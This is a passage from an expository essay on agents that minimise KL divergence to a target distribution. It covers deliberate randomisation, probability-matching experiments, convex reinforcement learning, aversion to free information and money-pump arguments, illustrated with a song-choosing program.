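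Csiszar reads the inequality as a version of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in the role of squared distance. If a person stands at the point in a field closest to a house outside it, the directions to the house and to any other point in the field must be at least 90 degrees apart, because otherwise a small step towards that other point would bring the person closer to the house. The squared distance from the other point to the house is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the person to each of them. For the agent, a step towards another point means giving a small probability to another action.

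The inequality also shows when the agent must randomise. If q1 gives zero probability to an outcome that q0 could produce, KL(q0‖q1) is infinite. KL(q0‖p) is finite when the target p has no zeros, so the inequality fails. With such a target, the agent never chooses one action with certainty if another could produce an outcome that the first rules out. When every action leads to a different sure outcome, the agent always randomises. Even if the target is (0.99, 0.01), it chooses the action leading to the second outcome 1% of the time.

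### Two menus

Suppose the music program has to choose a playlist, which then plays a random track, instead of choosing a song directly. The target is still 0.7 for a familiar song and 0.3 for a new one. On the first menu, one playlist plays a familiar song with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2.

Always using the first playlist would give a divergence of 0.116. The program would do this only if 0.534 ≥ 1.363 + 0.116, which is false, so it mixes the two playlists. It uses the first with probability 5/7 and the second with probability 2/7, so a familiar song comes up with probability 5/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.2 = 0.7, which matches the target.

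On the second menu, the first playlist yields a familiar song with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. The condition becomes 0.534 ≥ 0.335 + 0.023, which holds, so the program always uses the first playlist. That playlist already plays new songs more often than the program's target, and any use of the other would move the frequency further from the target. An evidence maximiser would do the same, so an observer who saw only this menu could not tell the two agents apart.

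With two outcomes, the agent needs to randomise only if one action gives the familiar song a higher probability than the target, another gives it a lower probability, and none matches the target exactly. If the first menu also had a playlist with a 0.7 chance of a familiar song, the program could choose that instead. It is indifferent between randomness from its own coin and from the playlist.

Noise in the environment can replace deliberate randomisation. Suppose the program selects a familiar or a new song, but the player sometimes plays the other kind by mistake.

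| Player's error rate | How often the program asks for a familiar song | Resulting probability of a familiar song |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.6 |

With three or more outcomes, an agent may randomise and still miss its target. Suppose the target gives a third each to familiar songs, new songs and jingles, but the program can play only the first two. It then plays each half the time and remains 0.405 nats from the target.

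A new action can also make an old one useful. Suppose the program still aims for one third each of familiar songs, new songs and jingles, and has two playlists, one with only familiar songs and one with familiar and new songs in equal numbers. It always uses the second, because the first would only add more familiar songs. If it then gets a third playlist, with new songs and jingles in equal numbers, it can match its target exactly by using the first playlist a third of the time and the third two thirds of the time. It therefore starts using the first playlist, which it had never used, and stops using the second. An expected-utility maximiser could not change in this way, since an action that is worse than another stays worse whatever other actions are available.

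### Does this explain probability matching?

In probability matching, people choose each option about as often as it yields a reward. Millidge and colleagues regard this behaviour as a natural result of minimising a divergence, and conclude that it is not simply irrational.

Their simulation with a two-peaked target doesn't test this claim. The target is a sum of two bell curves with means of 1 and 4 and variances of 1 and 0.4, and the achieved distribution is also built from two bell curves, whose means and variances the optimiser can set freely. The optimiser can therefore produce the target exactly, and a KL minimiser is bound to do so. Someone who plays a bandit task, repeatedly choosing between options with different chances of paying out, can produce a much smaller range of distributions.

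Millidge and colleagues define the target over the agent's observations, and the obvious observation in a bandit task is whether the agent is paid. The target probability of being paid that produces matching then depends on the task. It is 0.82 when the options pay 90% and 10% of the time, 0.58 when they pay 70% and 30%, and 0.52 when they pay 60% and 40%. A person who matched in all three tasks would therefore have to want to be paid less often in the harder ones.

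A fixed target also gives the wrong prediction. An agent that wants to be paid with probability 0.82 matches in the first task, but in the second it can reach at most 0.7, so it always picks the better option. Matching would therefore disappear as the options became more alike.

The claim is more plausible if the target is a distribution over actions. An agent that aims to choose each option with probability proportional to exp(payoff chance/β), with β = 0.364, picks the better option 90% of the time in the first task, 75% in the second and 63% in the third, which is close to matching throughout. But this agent cares which button it presses as well as whether it gets paid, and it has to recalculate its target whenever it learns new payoff rates. It behaves like someone who values payment and also likes to vary their choices.

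Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may make up for the lost reward in more complex or changing environments, which could explain why a habit of matching would develop. But a person who knows the payoff rates, and knows they are stable, learns nothing by choosing the worse option, so information-seeking can't explain matching in that case.

An experiment by Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, described in Agranov and Ortoleva's survey, provides some evidence that matching is partly a mistake. Subjects made each of several decisions 20 times, and one of the 20 counted for payment. Many mixed their answers in matching tasks, in other choices between lotteries and in games. In a second version, subjects learned after each choice whether it was the one that counted. Mixing then fell significantly in the matching tasks, where one option is plainly worse, but not in the other decisions.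 Subjects with a stable preference for varied choices should have mixed as much in both versions.

### Economic models of deliberate randomisation

Economists also model people who randomise on purpose. Machina proposed in 1985 that someone with a fixed, non-linear ranking of lotteries might strictly prefer a mixture of lotteries to any one of them. Their choices look erratic but follow from a stable preference. The KL agent has a preference of this kind. Later economic models differ from the KL agent mainly in where the non-linearity enters.

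In a 2002 model by Mattsson and Weibull, controlling one's choices takes effort, which lowers utility by β times the KL divergence between a person's choice probabilities and some default probabilities. If the default is uniform, the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(expected utility/β), known as the logit rule. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki generalised this in 2015 to a larger family of penalties that includes entropy. Both models apply the penalty to the probabilities of actions, whereas a KL agent with a target over outcomes cares about the probabilities of outcomes.

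The two playlist menus show the difference. In the table, the evidence maximiser and the logit agent both have utility ln p, with β = 1 for the logit agent.

| Chance of a familiar song from the two playlists | Evidence maximiser uses the first | KL agent uses the first | Logit agent uses the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 100% | 71% | 64% |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The logit agent randomises on every menu, however noisy the actions already are. The KL agent stops randomising when the playlists themselves are noisy enough. If two actions have no possible outcomes in common, the entropy of the outcomes includes all the entropy of the agent's random choice between them. Both agents then choose each action with the same probability, provided the logit agent scores each action by its negative divergence.

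Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues developed a model with a different motive for randomising, published in 2019 as *Deliberately Stochastic*. As Agranov and Ortoleva describe it in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), the person has several utility functions for money and is unsure which to trust. For each function, they work out the sure sum that would be as good as the lottery, then value the lottery at the smallest of these sums.

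Suppose lottery M is worth 40 by one function and 60 by another, and lottery N is worth 60 by the first and 40 by the second. The cautious person values each lottery at the lower figure, 40. A coin toss between them is worth between 40 and 60 by either function, so this person prefers the toss. But all the functions increase with money, so this person never wants a chance of getting less when more is available. A KL agent may well want that chance if its target gives the smaller amount some probability.

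### People who change their answers

In a 2017 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether people randomise on purpose. Psychologists and economists had long known that people often give different answers when asked the same question again. But the repetitions in earlier experiments were usually far apart, so subjects might have changed their minds, forgotten their first answer or made a mistake.

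Eighty undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between the lotteries in each of ten pairs. Each lottery had up to four equally likely prizes. In three pairs, one lottery dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum and a better chance of reaching some. For example, one pair offered 98 tokens for sure or 103 for sure. Three other pairs were easy, with one lottery clearly better but not dominant. The last four were hard, such as a lottery paying 38 tokens with probability 0.75 and 77 otherwise, against an equal chance of 16 or 94.

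In the first part of the experiment, each pair came up four times, with other questions in between and no warning that questions would repeat. On one of the four occasions, subjects could also pay a token to have a computer toss a coin for them. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the experimenters announced this in advance. Subjects were paid for one round, drawn at random from both parts, at 20 tokens to the dollar. They therefore could not build a portfolio by spreading their answers over several bets; choosing M twice and N once, for example, produced a mixture of M and N.

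When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of subjects gave different answers to the same question at least once, and 71% still did when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all the switching occurred on the hard questions. Of the 80 subjects, 29% paid for the coin at least once.

Agranov and Ortoleva considered two rival explanations. In random-utility models, a person always maximises expected utility, but the utility function changes with mood or circumstances. In models of bounded rationality, preferences are stable and people make mistakes. Agranov and Ortoleva assumed that utility stays constant over consecutive repetitions, and that people gather no new evidence about a question they have just answered. Both kinds of model then predict switching when the repetitions are far apart but not when they come in a row.

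That pattern fitted 23% of subjects, while 61% switched in both parts but never when one lottery dominated the other. The response times support the second assumption. Subjects took a median of 7 seconds on the first of three consecutive hard questions and 2 seconds on each of the next two, about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

The assumption about utility is harder to defend. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their data cannot exclude a model in which utility changes even between consecutive questions. The paid coin toss is better evidence against random utility, because someone maximising expected utility at that moment has no reason to pay for it, whatever their current utility function. But fewer than a third of subjects bought it, so it doesn't rule out random utility for the rest.

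Subjects also explained their choices in a questionnaire, and two coders classified the answers. The coders agreed on 52 of the subjects who had switched in the consecutive part. Of these, 79% said they had switched deliberately, 12% said they had changed their minds, and only one claimed to have been indifferent. The usual reason given was hedging or diversification. These answers agree with the choices, though people can invent reasons afterwards and the questionnaire did not reward accuracy.

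Three shorter experiments tested whether the result depended on small stakes or on lotteries. With stakes ten times as high, 50% of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology varied their answers to a hard question. In the other two experiments, 34% of 47 students varied their answers when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 did so when choosing how to divide money among themselves and two others.

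Other methods give similar results. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) let subjects randomise between a lottery and each of a series of alternatives, and most did so in most questions. According to their earlier survey, when the choice was between a sure sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, subjects on average wanted to randomise for every sure sum from $5.30 to $12. Ordinary indifference would occur at only one sum. In a study of German university admissions by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, also cited in the survey, applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at once, only one of which would count, and 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other although they had no strategic reason to.

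Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the main experiment with 109 students in Rome and a different set of lotteries. They counted how often a choice differed from the subject's first choice on the same pair. The rate was 34% on easy pairs and 38% on hard ones when the repetitions were far apart, and 20% and 27% when they were consecutive. Subjects switched less when they could anticipate the repetition, but most of the switching remained.

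This confirms that people switch knowingly, but not that they do so only when a choice is hard. Once Manghi and colleagues excluded the pairs with a dominant option, difficulty no longer predicted switching. But the two experiments may differ in what counts as an easy question. One of the easy pairs in Rome offered a 37.5% chance of 10 or a 12.5% chance of 30, which have the same expected value. Manghi and colleagues found the most switching when a subject chose the lottery with the better chance of the top prize while other features, such as the risk of getting nothing, favoured the other lottery. They suggest that people occasionally try the high-stakes option.

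### Do people randomise like a KL agent?

These experiments show that people sometimes randomise deliberately, which expected utility doesn't explain, but not that people have target distributions. Several results are evidence that they don't.

The clearest case is the choice between 98 and 103 tokens. A KL agent whose target gives both sums some probability would sometimes take the 98, but every subject always took the 103. A steep target would make taking the 98 rare. Suppose the target probability rises exponentially with money, steeply enough that the agent takes the 98 only once in a hundred times. In the hard question above, where the lotteries have expected values of 47.75 and 55 tokens, the same agent would pick the first lottery about once in 900 times. But 48% of subjects varied their answers when that question was repeated three times in a row.

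Agranov and Ortoleva estimated each subject's attitude to risk from a separate investment task, and the resulting differences in expected utility did not account for the pattern of switching, although risk aversion could make the two lotteries more nearly equal for some subjects. The logit rule does not fit the choices well either. In one question, subjects chose between 17 tokens for sure and a lottery that paid either 17 or 18, which was worth half a token more on average. Logit agents should waver over such a small difference, but at most 6% of subjects did.

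The cautious model fits these results better because it allows randomisation only where the person's utility functions disagree. It also predicts that people who randomise will tend to show the Allais pattern, which a KL agent cannot show. In the experiment, subjects who switched in consecutive repetitions were somewhat more likely to show Allais-type violations (correlation 0.22).

People may also treat gains and losses differently. Agranov and Ortoleva's survey mentions early results in which subjects liked to randomise over gains but disliked doing so over losses. The entropy term rewards a KL agent for spreading its outcomes in both cases. The survey also raises the possibility that people randomise because they can't compare the options at all. That would violate completeness, an axiom that a KL agent satisfies.

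## Are the target's probabilities chances, frequencies or beliefs?

A target of 70% familiar songs could describe the chance that the next song is familiar, the share of familiar songs in an evening's listening, or the program's confidence that the next song will be familiar. The KL formula applies to all three, but whether the agent is coherent depends on which one the target describes. An agent with a target for chances violates the independence axiom. An agent that wants the right shares in each run is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and it doesn't need to randomise if it remembers what it has played. An agent with a target for its own beliefs treats its uncertainty about the next song as if it were variety in the music, and may give up something it values to avoid learning more.

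### Chances in a single run

The examples so far have mostly used chances. If the program plays one song, that song is either familiar or new, so only its chance of being familiar can be 0.7. The program therefore has to randomise, and its preference for a mixture over either song alone violates independence.

It is less clear whether an ordinary computer can produce such chances. Most programs randomise with a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into irregular-looking output. Once the program has its seed, one of the two songs is certain, so on a strict view of chance its divergence is 0.357 or 1.204, not 0. The program still matches its target if the probabilities are beliefs, because nobody without the seed can predict the song, or if they are frequencies, because about seven songs in ten turn out to be familiar over a long evening.

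### Shares within a run

A run with several steps can contain the target's whole mix. Suppose the program plays two songs and the target is half familiar songs (A) and half new ones (B). Several policies match the target's shares in expectation.

| Policy | Possible runs | Expected share of A | Divergence of the expected shares | Average divergence of each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and stay with the result | AA, BB | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
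| Toss a coin before each song | AA, AB, BA, BB | 0.5 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Alternate | AB | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the program tosses a coin once and plays the same kind of song from then on, half of all songs are familiar on average, but each listener hears only one kind. Every run is therefore ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats from the target of an even mix. Alternating familiar and unfamiliar songs gives every listener that mix without any randomness.

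The last two columns correspond to different goals. An expected-share agent averages the shares over all possible runs and then applies the KL formula, so it is indifferent among the three policies. A per-run agent applies the formula to each run and then averages the results, so it prefers to alternate.

The per-run agent maximises expected utility, with runs as the outcomes. Each run has a fixed utility, −KL(f‖p), where f is the frequency of each kind of song in that run and p is the target. AB and BA have utility 0, while AA and BB have utility −0.693. The agent maximises the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each run. Runs with the same frequencies have the same utility, so we could also treat the frequencies as the outcomes. All four axioms hold if none of the target's probabilities is zero.

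The expected-share agent still violates independence. The expected share of familiar songs is the chance that a song picked at random from the run is familiar, so a target for expected shares is a target for chances in another form. With a target of (0.7, 0.3), the expected-share agent prefers a 0.7 chance of AA and a 0.3 chance of BB to AA for certain. The per-run agent values that mixture at 0.7 × (−0.357) + 0.3 × (−1.204) = −0.611, so it prefers AA for certain, which it values at −0.357.

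How closely a per-run agent can match its target depends on the length of the run. With two songs and a target of (0.7, 0.3), it plays one of each, which gives a divergence of 0.087 nats. With three songs, it plays two familiar and one new, and the divergence falls to 0.003. With ten songs, the divergence can be zero. With a single song, the frequencies are always 1 and 0 and the utility of the run is ln p(x), so the agent has the evidence objective and always plays a familiar song. The agent satisfies independence at every run length, although it acts like a maximiser of ln p in very short runs and like a distribution matcher in long ones.

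The program may also need to react to what has already happened. Suppose the target is half and half again, but the player plays the wrong kind of song 10% of the time. If the program requests A and then B regardless, the run is uneven whenever exactly one request goes wrong, which has probability 0.18. If it checks which kind played first and then requests the other, only a mistake on the second song matters, so the probability falls to 0.1 and the average divergence falls from 0.125 to 0.069.

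### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied the general form of this difference. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward in each state and maximises the expected total. Convex reinforcement learning replaces the total with a convex function of how often the agent visits each state, such as the KL divergence from a demonstrator's frequencies. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that most work in this field scores the expected frequencies. They call this the "infinite trials" objective, because the expected frequencies are those pooled over infinitely many runs. The "finite trials" objective scores the frequencies in the runs that actually take place, then averages that score over the possible outcomes.

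With ordinary rewards the two objectives agree, because the total reward is linear in the frequencies. With a convex function they can differ. By Jensen's inequality, a policy's expected frequencies are at least as close to the target as the frequencies in its individual runs are on average.

Mutti and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by optimising for infinite trials when someone will judge it on n runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most:

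4LT √( 2S ln(4T/δ) / n )

T is the length of a run, S is the number of states, and L caps how fast the score can change with the frequencies. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so the two objectives converge as n grows. For a single run, the bound is too loose to be informative. With twelve steps, two states, L = 1 and 95% confidence, it is about 250, although no two scores can differ by more than 2 in this case. It drops below 2 only after about 16,000 runs. The proof also doesn't fully cover KL divergence, because the slope of q ln q is unbounded as q approaches zero.

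The experiments are better evidence that the loss is real. In one, the agent moved between two states for twelve steps and tried to match an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The score was the reverse KL, KL(f‖p). Across 1,000 runs, the policy optimised for a single run matched the expert perfectly, while the policy optimised for infinite trials failed to match in some runs. In another experiment, the agent had six steps to spread its visits evenly over three states. The single-run policy, which was deterministic but depended on the history, always succeeded. The infinite-trials policy randomised in every state and sometimes spread its visits unevenly. Mutti and colleagues chose very simple environments, so these results show that the gap exists but not how large it usually is.

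To find the single-run policy, they treated the complete history so far as the current state and gave the agent one reward at the end, equal to the score of the whole run. This turns a convex problem into a standard one and is the same step as making runs the outcomes of a utility function. The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) show that the agent can replace the history with its current state and a running tally of visits that gives early visits more weight. They also prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal for a run of fixed length, which is the earlier argument against coin-tossing applied to whole policies.

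Finding that deterministic policy can be very hard. If songs differ in length and the target concerns listening time, the program has to find songs whose lengths add up to exactly 70% of the evening. This resembles the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Santos and colleagues use subset-sum to prove that single-run planning is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. Mutti and colleagues describe the infinite-trials problem as largely tractable, which gives designers a practical reason to score expected frequencies even when they care about individual runs.

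A planner that searches ahead from the current position can still do well. Santos and colleagues compared such a planner with a policy optimised for expected frequencies, scoring each by its squared distance from a demonstrator's frequencies, so lower is better. On FrozenLake, a small grid game, the planner averaged 0.02 and the policy 0.05. On a task in which a car has to climb a hill, the planner averaged 0.04 and the policy 0.07, and on a taxi game both averaged 0.05. Each average covers only ten runs.

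### Long runs and many runs

Mutti and colleagues suggested that the gap between expected and actual frequencies fades when runs go on forever. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that this depends on whether the agent can get stuck. In their counterexample, the agent's first move takes it to one of two states, where it stays forever, like the program that tosses once and never switches. However long that program plays, each listener hears only one kind of song, so the average divergence from an even target remains 0.693.

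If the system always ends up moving among one set of states that it keeps revisiting, a policy that follows the same rule at every step has the same long-run frequencies in every run, so the gap disappears. Tossing a fresh coin before each song is then as good as alternating in the limit, but a little worse in a finite run. With a target of 70% familiar and 30% new songs, choosing each of ten songs at random with those probabilities leaves an average divergence of 0.055, while a fixed list of seven familiar and three new songs leaves none.

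The gap also persists if later steps count less toward the score, as they often do in reinforcement learning. Suppose each song counts for 90% as much as the one before. A program that tosses a fair coin before every song then stays about 0.03 nats from an even target on average, even in an endless run, because the first few songs count the most. In another experiment, Santos and colleagues added a small chance of jumping from any state to any other. This removed the gap for long-run averages but not for discounted scores.

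A target can also describe frequencies across runs. For example, a program that plays one song to each of ten listeners can keep count and give seven of them a familiar song and three a new one. The two research groups assume that the agent cannot keep count across runs, since the runs are independent and the agent follows the same policy in each. Suppose that policy is to toss a fair coin once per run and stay with the result. If one pools the songs from several runs, the average divergence from an even target is 0.347 with two runs, 0.053 with ten and 0.005 with a hundred.

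Copies of a program that cannot communicate or tell themselves apart are in that position. If two copies each play one song, any deterministic rule makes both play the same kind, for a divergence of 0.693. If each tosses its own coin, they play different kinds half the time, and the average divergence is 0.347. An expected-utility maximiser with the pooled frequencies as its outcomes would therefore want the copies to randomise. This is consistent with the rule that mixing never helps such an agent, because separate coins can produce one A and one B, which no shared deterministic rule can do. A single coin that both copies could see would not help, because they would still play the same kind.

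Deliberate randomisation alone does not show that an agent violates independence. An observer also needs to know whether the agent could have produced the same frequencies by keeping count.

### Beliefs

In active inference, the agent compares its target with a distribution it predicts from what it currently knows. The achieved distribution q then describes the agent's beliefs about the outcome, and anything the agent doesn't know makes q more spread out.

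Suppose a fair coin toss at the factory decided whether a player would play only familiar songs or only new ones, and the program doesn't know the result. Its beliefs are (0.5, 0.5), so it matches an even target perfectly, although the player will never switch between the two kinds. If the program looks up the result, its beliefs become (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the divergence rises to 0.693 even though the music hasn't changed.

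This happens with every informative observation. Let X be the outcome and O the observation. After seeing a particular result o, the agent believes q(x|o). For any pair of outcome and observation:

ln( q(x|o) / p(x) ) = ln( q(x|o) / q(x) ) + ln( q(x) / p(x) )

Now average both sides over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities. The left side becomes the expected divergence after the observation. The last term becomes KL(q‖p), the divergence before it. The term in between becomes the mutual information between X and O, which is the average reduction in the entropy of X from learning O. So:

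expected KL after observing O = KL(q‖p) + I(X; O)

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if O carries no information about X. So, on average, learning about the outcome moves the agent's beliefs away from the target unless the agent can act on what it learns. This is again due to the entropy term. The agent's possible beliefs after learning average out to its present beliefs, so the expected value of the evidence objective stays the same while expected entropy falls.

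If the observation reveals the outcome completely, the mutual information equals H(q), and the right side becomes KL(q‖p) + H(q), which is the evidence objective with the sign reversed. An agent that scores itself only once it knows the outcome is therefore an expected-utility maximiser.

The identity also measures the gap between expected shares and per-run shares. If a song is picked at random from a run and O is the complete run, the expected divergence after observing O is the average divergence of each run. The mutual information is then the difference between the two right-hand columns of the two-song table. It is 0.693 for the program that tosses once, because an observer who has seen the run knows which kind of song a random pick will be. It is 0 for the program that alternates, because seeing the run doesn't change the observer's probabilities for the pick.

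### Paying not to know

Whether this makes an agent avoid information depends on when it calculates its score. An agent that judges its plans ex ante, by the overall distribution of outcomes, doesn't care whether it looks up the factory's coin toss, because that distribution is (0.5, 0.5) either way. But an agent that rescores itself after each observation, and judges a plan by the average score it expects to have just before the music starts, would accept a loss of up to 0.693 nats to avoid learning the result. It would accept a loss of up to 0.193 nats to avoid a report that is right 80% of the time. If it had already seen the result, it would accept a loss of up to 0.693 nats to forget it.

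The same agent can still value a fact it can act on. Suppose its target is a 0.9 probability of a familiar song and 0.1 of a new one, a fair coin has decided which kind is next in the queue, and the program can only swap that song for the other kind. Without looking, its divergence is 0.511 nats. Looking alone raises the average to 1.204, but the program can then swap out any new song, so it always plays a familiar one and the divergence falls to 0.105. Learning which kind is queued therefore improves its score by about 0.405 nats, even though the score still penalizes certainty.

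On the standard view of rational choice, a coherent agent has no aversion to free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson anticipated it in 1931. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by conditioning on what it observes. The expected utility of any action is then the average of its expected utilities after each possible observation. An agent that looks first can choose the best action for each observation, so on average it does at least as well as with any action chosen in advance.

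The step about averages fails for a rescoring KL agent, because its score before an observation exceeds its average score afterwards by the mutual information. Observing is therefore worthwhile only if the freedom to choose later raises the average score by at least that much.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every agent that violates independence will similarly show an aversion to information in some choice situation. The earlier example of the biased coin is one such situation, even though the program's target there concerns chances. Tails has probability 0.7 and brings a familiar song. If the program has to choose in advance what to play on heads, it picks B and matches its target. If it sees heads first and then considers only the songs that are still possible, it picks A. It then plays a familiar song however the coin lands, which gives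 an ex ante divergence of 0.357, so at the start it would accept a penalty of up to that amount to keep the coin hidden. If it could toss a second coin after seeing heads, the ex ante divergence would still be 0.130.

In this example, information harms the program by changing what it does, so the program can look at the coin without harm if it sticks to its original plan. Sticking to a plan cannot help the agent that pays not to learn about the factory's coin toss, because that agent has no decision left to make and its loss comes from the score itself.

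Wheeler, discussing Good's principle, maintains that supposed exceptions always involve some hidden downside to learning. That describes the rescoring agent well. If an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, it must include the agent's final beliefs. Each final belief then has a fixed utility, −KL(belief‖p), and the agent maximises the average, just as the per-run agent does with frequencies. So described, the agent satisfies independence and values uncertainty for its own sake, like someone who avoids hearing how a film ends. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because looking changes the agent's beliefs, which are part of the outcome.

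If its outcomes are only songs, however, the agent also violates Reduction, because it gives a gamble that reveals something along the way a lower score than a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, studies people with a related preference, who value a lottery stage by stage and want all the uncertainty to resolve at once. He cites experiments in which people seem more averse to a risk that resolves gradually. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, observes that Wakker's defence of independence addresses a set-up in which lotteries are probability distributions over prizes and a mixture is the distribution that results from multiplying out the probabilities. An agent with preferences about its own knowledge doesn't fit that set-up.

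Philosophers also disagree about how far Good's result extends. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, argues that the conclusion doesn't hold in general because the proof's assumptions can fail. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise for a single probability, although it describes as compelling the view that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational. So an aversion to information doesn't by itself prove that an agent is incoherent. But it is a poor result for a designer who wanted varied music, because the program can satisfy its target by staying ignorant. A target for frequencies doesn't create an incentive to stay ignorant.

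### Information-seeking from the same identity

This aversion seems to clash with the finding of Millidge and colleagues that a divergence minimiser has a reason to explore. They derive it from the same identity with the terms rearranged. Their target concerns the agent's observations, and a hidden state of the world helps to produce those observations:

KL(predicted observations‖p) = average KL once the hidden state is given − information gain

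The information gain is the mutual information between the observation and the hidden state. If two policies have the same first term on the right, the agent prefers the one whose observations give it more information about that state.

Suppose a lamp behind a wall is equally likely to be red or green, and an agent wants to see each color half the time. The agent can choose one of three displays. The last column gives the ambiguity, the noise term that active inference adds to the divergence.

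| Display | Divergence from target | Average divergence once the lamp is given | Information gain | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the lamp | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Shows a random colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always shows red | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers the display that copies the lamp to the one that always shows red, and the whole difference is information gain. But it is indifferent between the copying display and the one that shows random colours, because both produce the right distribution of observations. A pure divergence minimiser favours varied observations, and information about the world is only one source of variety. The total that an active-inference agent minimises is 0 for the copying display and 0.693 for each of the other two, so that agent strictly prefers to learn about the lamp.

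The information-seeking agent and the information-averse agent minimise different sides of the identity. Millidge and colleagues' agent evaluates its predicted observations before it makes them, and it gains from observations that vary with a hidden state it has no preference about. The averse agent evaluates its beliefs after an observation about the thing its target describes. If the target were for the lamp itself to be red with probability 0.5, an agent that rescored its beliefs after looking would sacrifice up to 0.693 nats to see the display with random colours instead of the one that copies the lamp.

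## Can such an agent be money-pumped?

An exploiter can money-pump a KL agent that rescores its remaining options after a chance event, but gains nothing from one that carries out the plan it judged best at the start. A KL agent also can't be money-pumped if no chance event comes between its choices, even when it considers only one offer at a time.

### Trades among fixed lotteries

Talk of payment requires an assumption about how money enters the agent's goal. Here the target covers only the songs, and every payment is a separate cost, converted into nats at a fixed rate. The agent minimises:

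KL(q‖p) + expected payments

On this assumption, paying for nothing is always a loss. It might not be if the target also covered money. A program whose target gave probability 0.5 to having spent a penny would meet that target by throwing a penny away half the time, and someone who took the penny would be helping it do so.

No cycle of trades can exploit the agent, because its ranking is transitive. With the target (0.7, 0.3), for example, the program would pay up to 0.087 to exchange a fair toss between a familiar song (A) and a new one (B) for a lottery that matches the target exactly. It would then demand at least 0.357 to accept A for sure, and pay up to 0.270 to return to the fair toss. Someone who made all three trades with it would collect at most 0.357 and pay out at least 0.357. No cycle of lotteries with finite divergences can yield a profit, because the changes in divergence add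 up to zero.

*Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that an agent with transitive preferences is immune to any pump that returns both sides to the same assets and lotteries, provided no lottery has come due in the meantime. The post traces the remaining pumps to violations of independence. They work because a lottery that comes due leaves the agent holding a sure outcome instead of the lottery.

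### Buying the same coin toss again

Suppose the program's target is even, (0.5, 0.5), and a familiar song is in the queue. Its divergence is then ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Someone offers, for 0.1 nats, to toss a fair coin that decides whether the queue gets a familiar or a new song. The toss would reduce the divergence to zero, so the program pays. Once the coin lands, the queue again holds one known song. If the program considers only what can still happen, its divergence is back at 0.693, and it pays for another toss.

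This can continue indefinitely. After seven tosses the program has given up 0.7 nats, more than the 0.693 it stood to gain at the start. Only the first toss had any ex ante value to the program, because it already gave the two kinds of song equal chances.

*Money-Pump Arguments* calls this way of choosing myopic, because the agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. Foresight stops the losses if the program knows how many offers will come. If there will be ten, the program can predict that it will accept the tenth, since it will then be holding a known song. That last toss will make the odds even whatever happens before it, so the first nine are worthless and the program declines them. It gives up 0.1 nats in total to get even odds, which it could not have got without giving something up.

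Foresight helps less when the program doesn't know which offer is the last. Suppose each offer has a 50% chance of being followed by another. If the program declines now but would accept the next offer, the song in the queue has a 0.75 chance of playing and a song of the other kind has a 0.25 chance. The divergence is then 0.131 nats, so it is worth paying 0.1 to remove it. The same calculation holds at every later offer, so the program pays each time, for an average total of 0.2 nats, although a single toss for 0.1 would have given the same odds.

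Machina's 1989 example of a mother with one indivisible treat has the same structure. In the version from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she can give the treat to her daughter Abbie, give it to her son Ben, or flip a fair coin to decide. She likes the coin flip best because it is fairest, and she would pick Ben if she had to choose a child. A KL agent with a target of 0.45 for Abbie and 0.55 for Ben ranks the options the same way, with divergences of 0.005 for the coin flip, 0.598 for Ben and 0.799 for Abbie.

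Now the coin lands heads, and Abbie is about to get the treat. The mother ranks a new toss above giving it to Abbie for certain, so Ben could ask for one. If he wins it, Abbie could ask for a third. A mother who judged only by what was still possible would never hand over the treat. In practice, a parent tosses once and tells the loser that they had a fair chance. The book calls it absurd to deny that a rational agent can value fairness. The mother's ranking does no harm here as long as she remembers the first toss.

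### Abandoning a plan

In the next example, the program has a real decision to make after the coin lands. The target is (0.6, 0.4). On heads, a familiar song plays. On tails, the program can choose any mixture of familiar and new songs.

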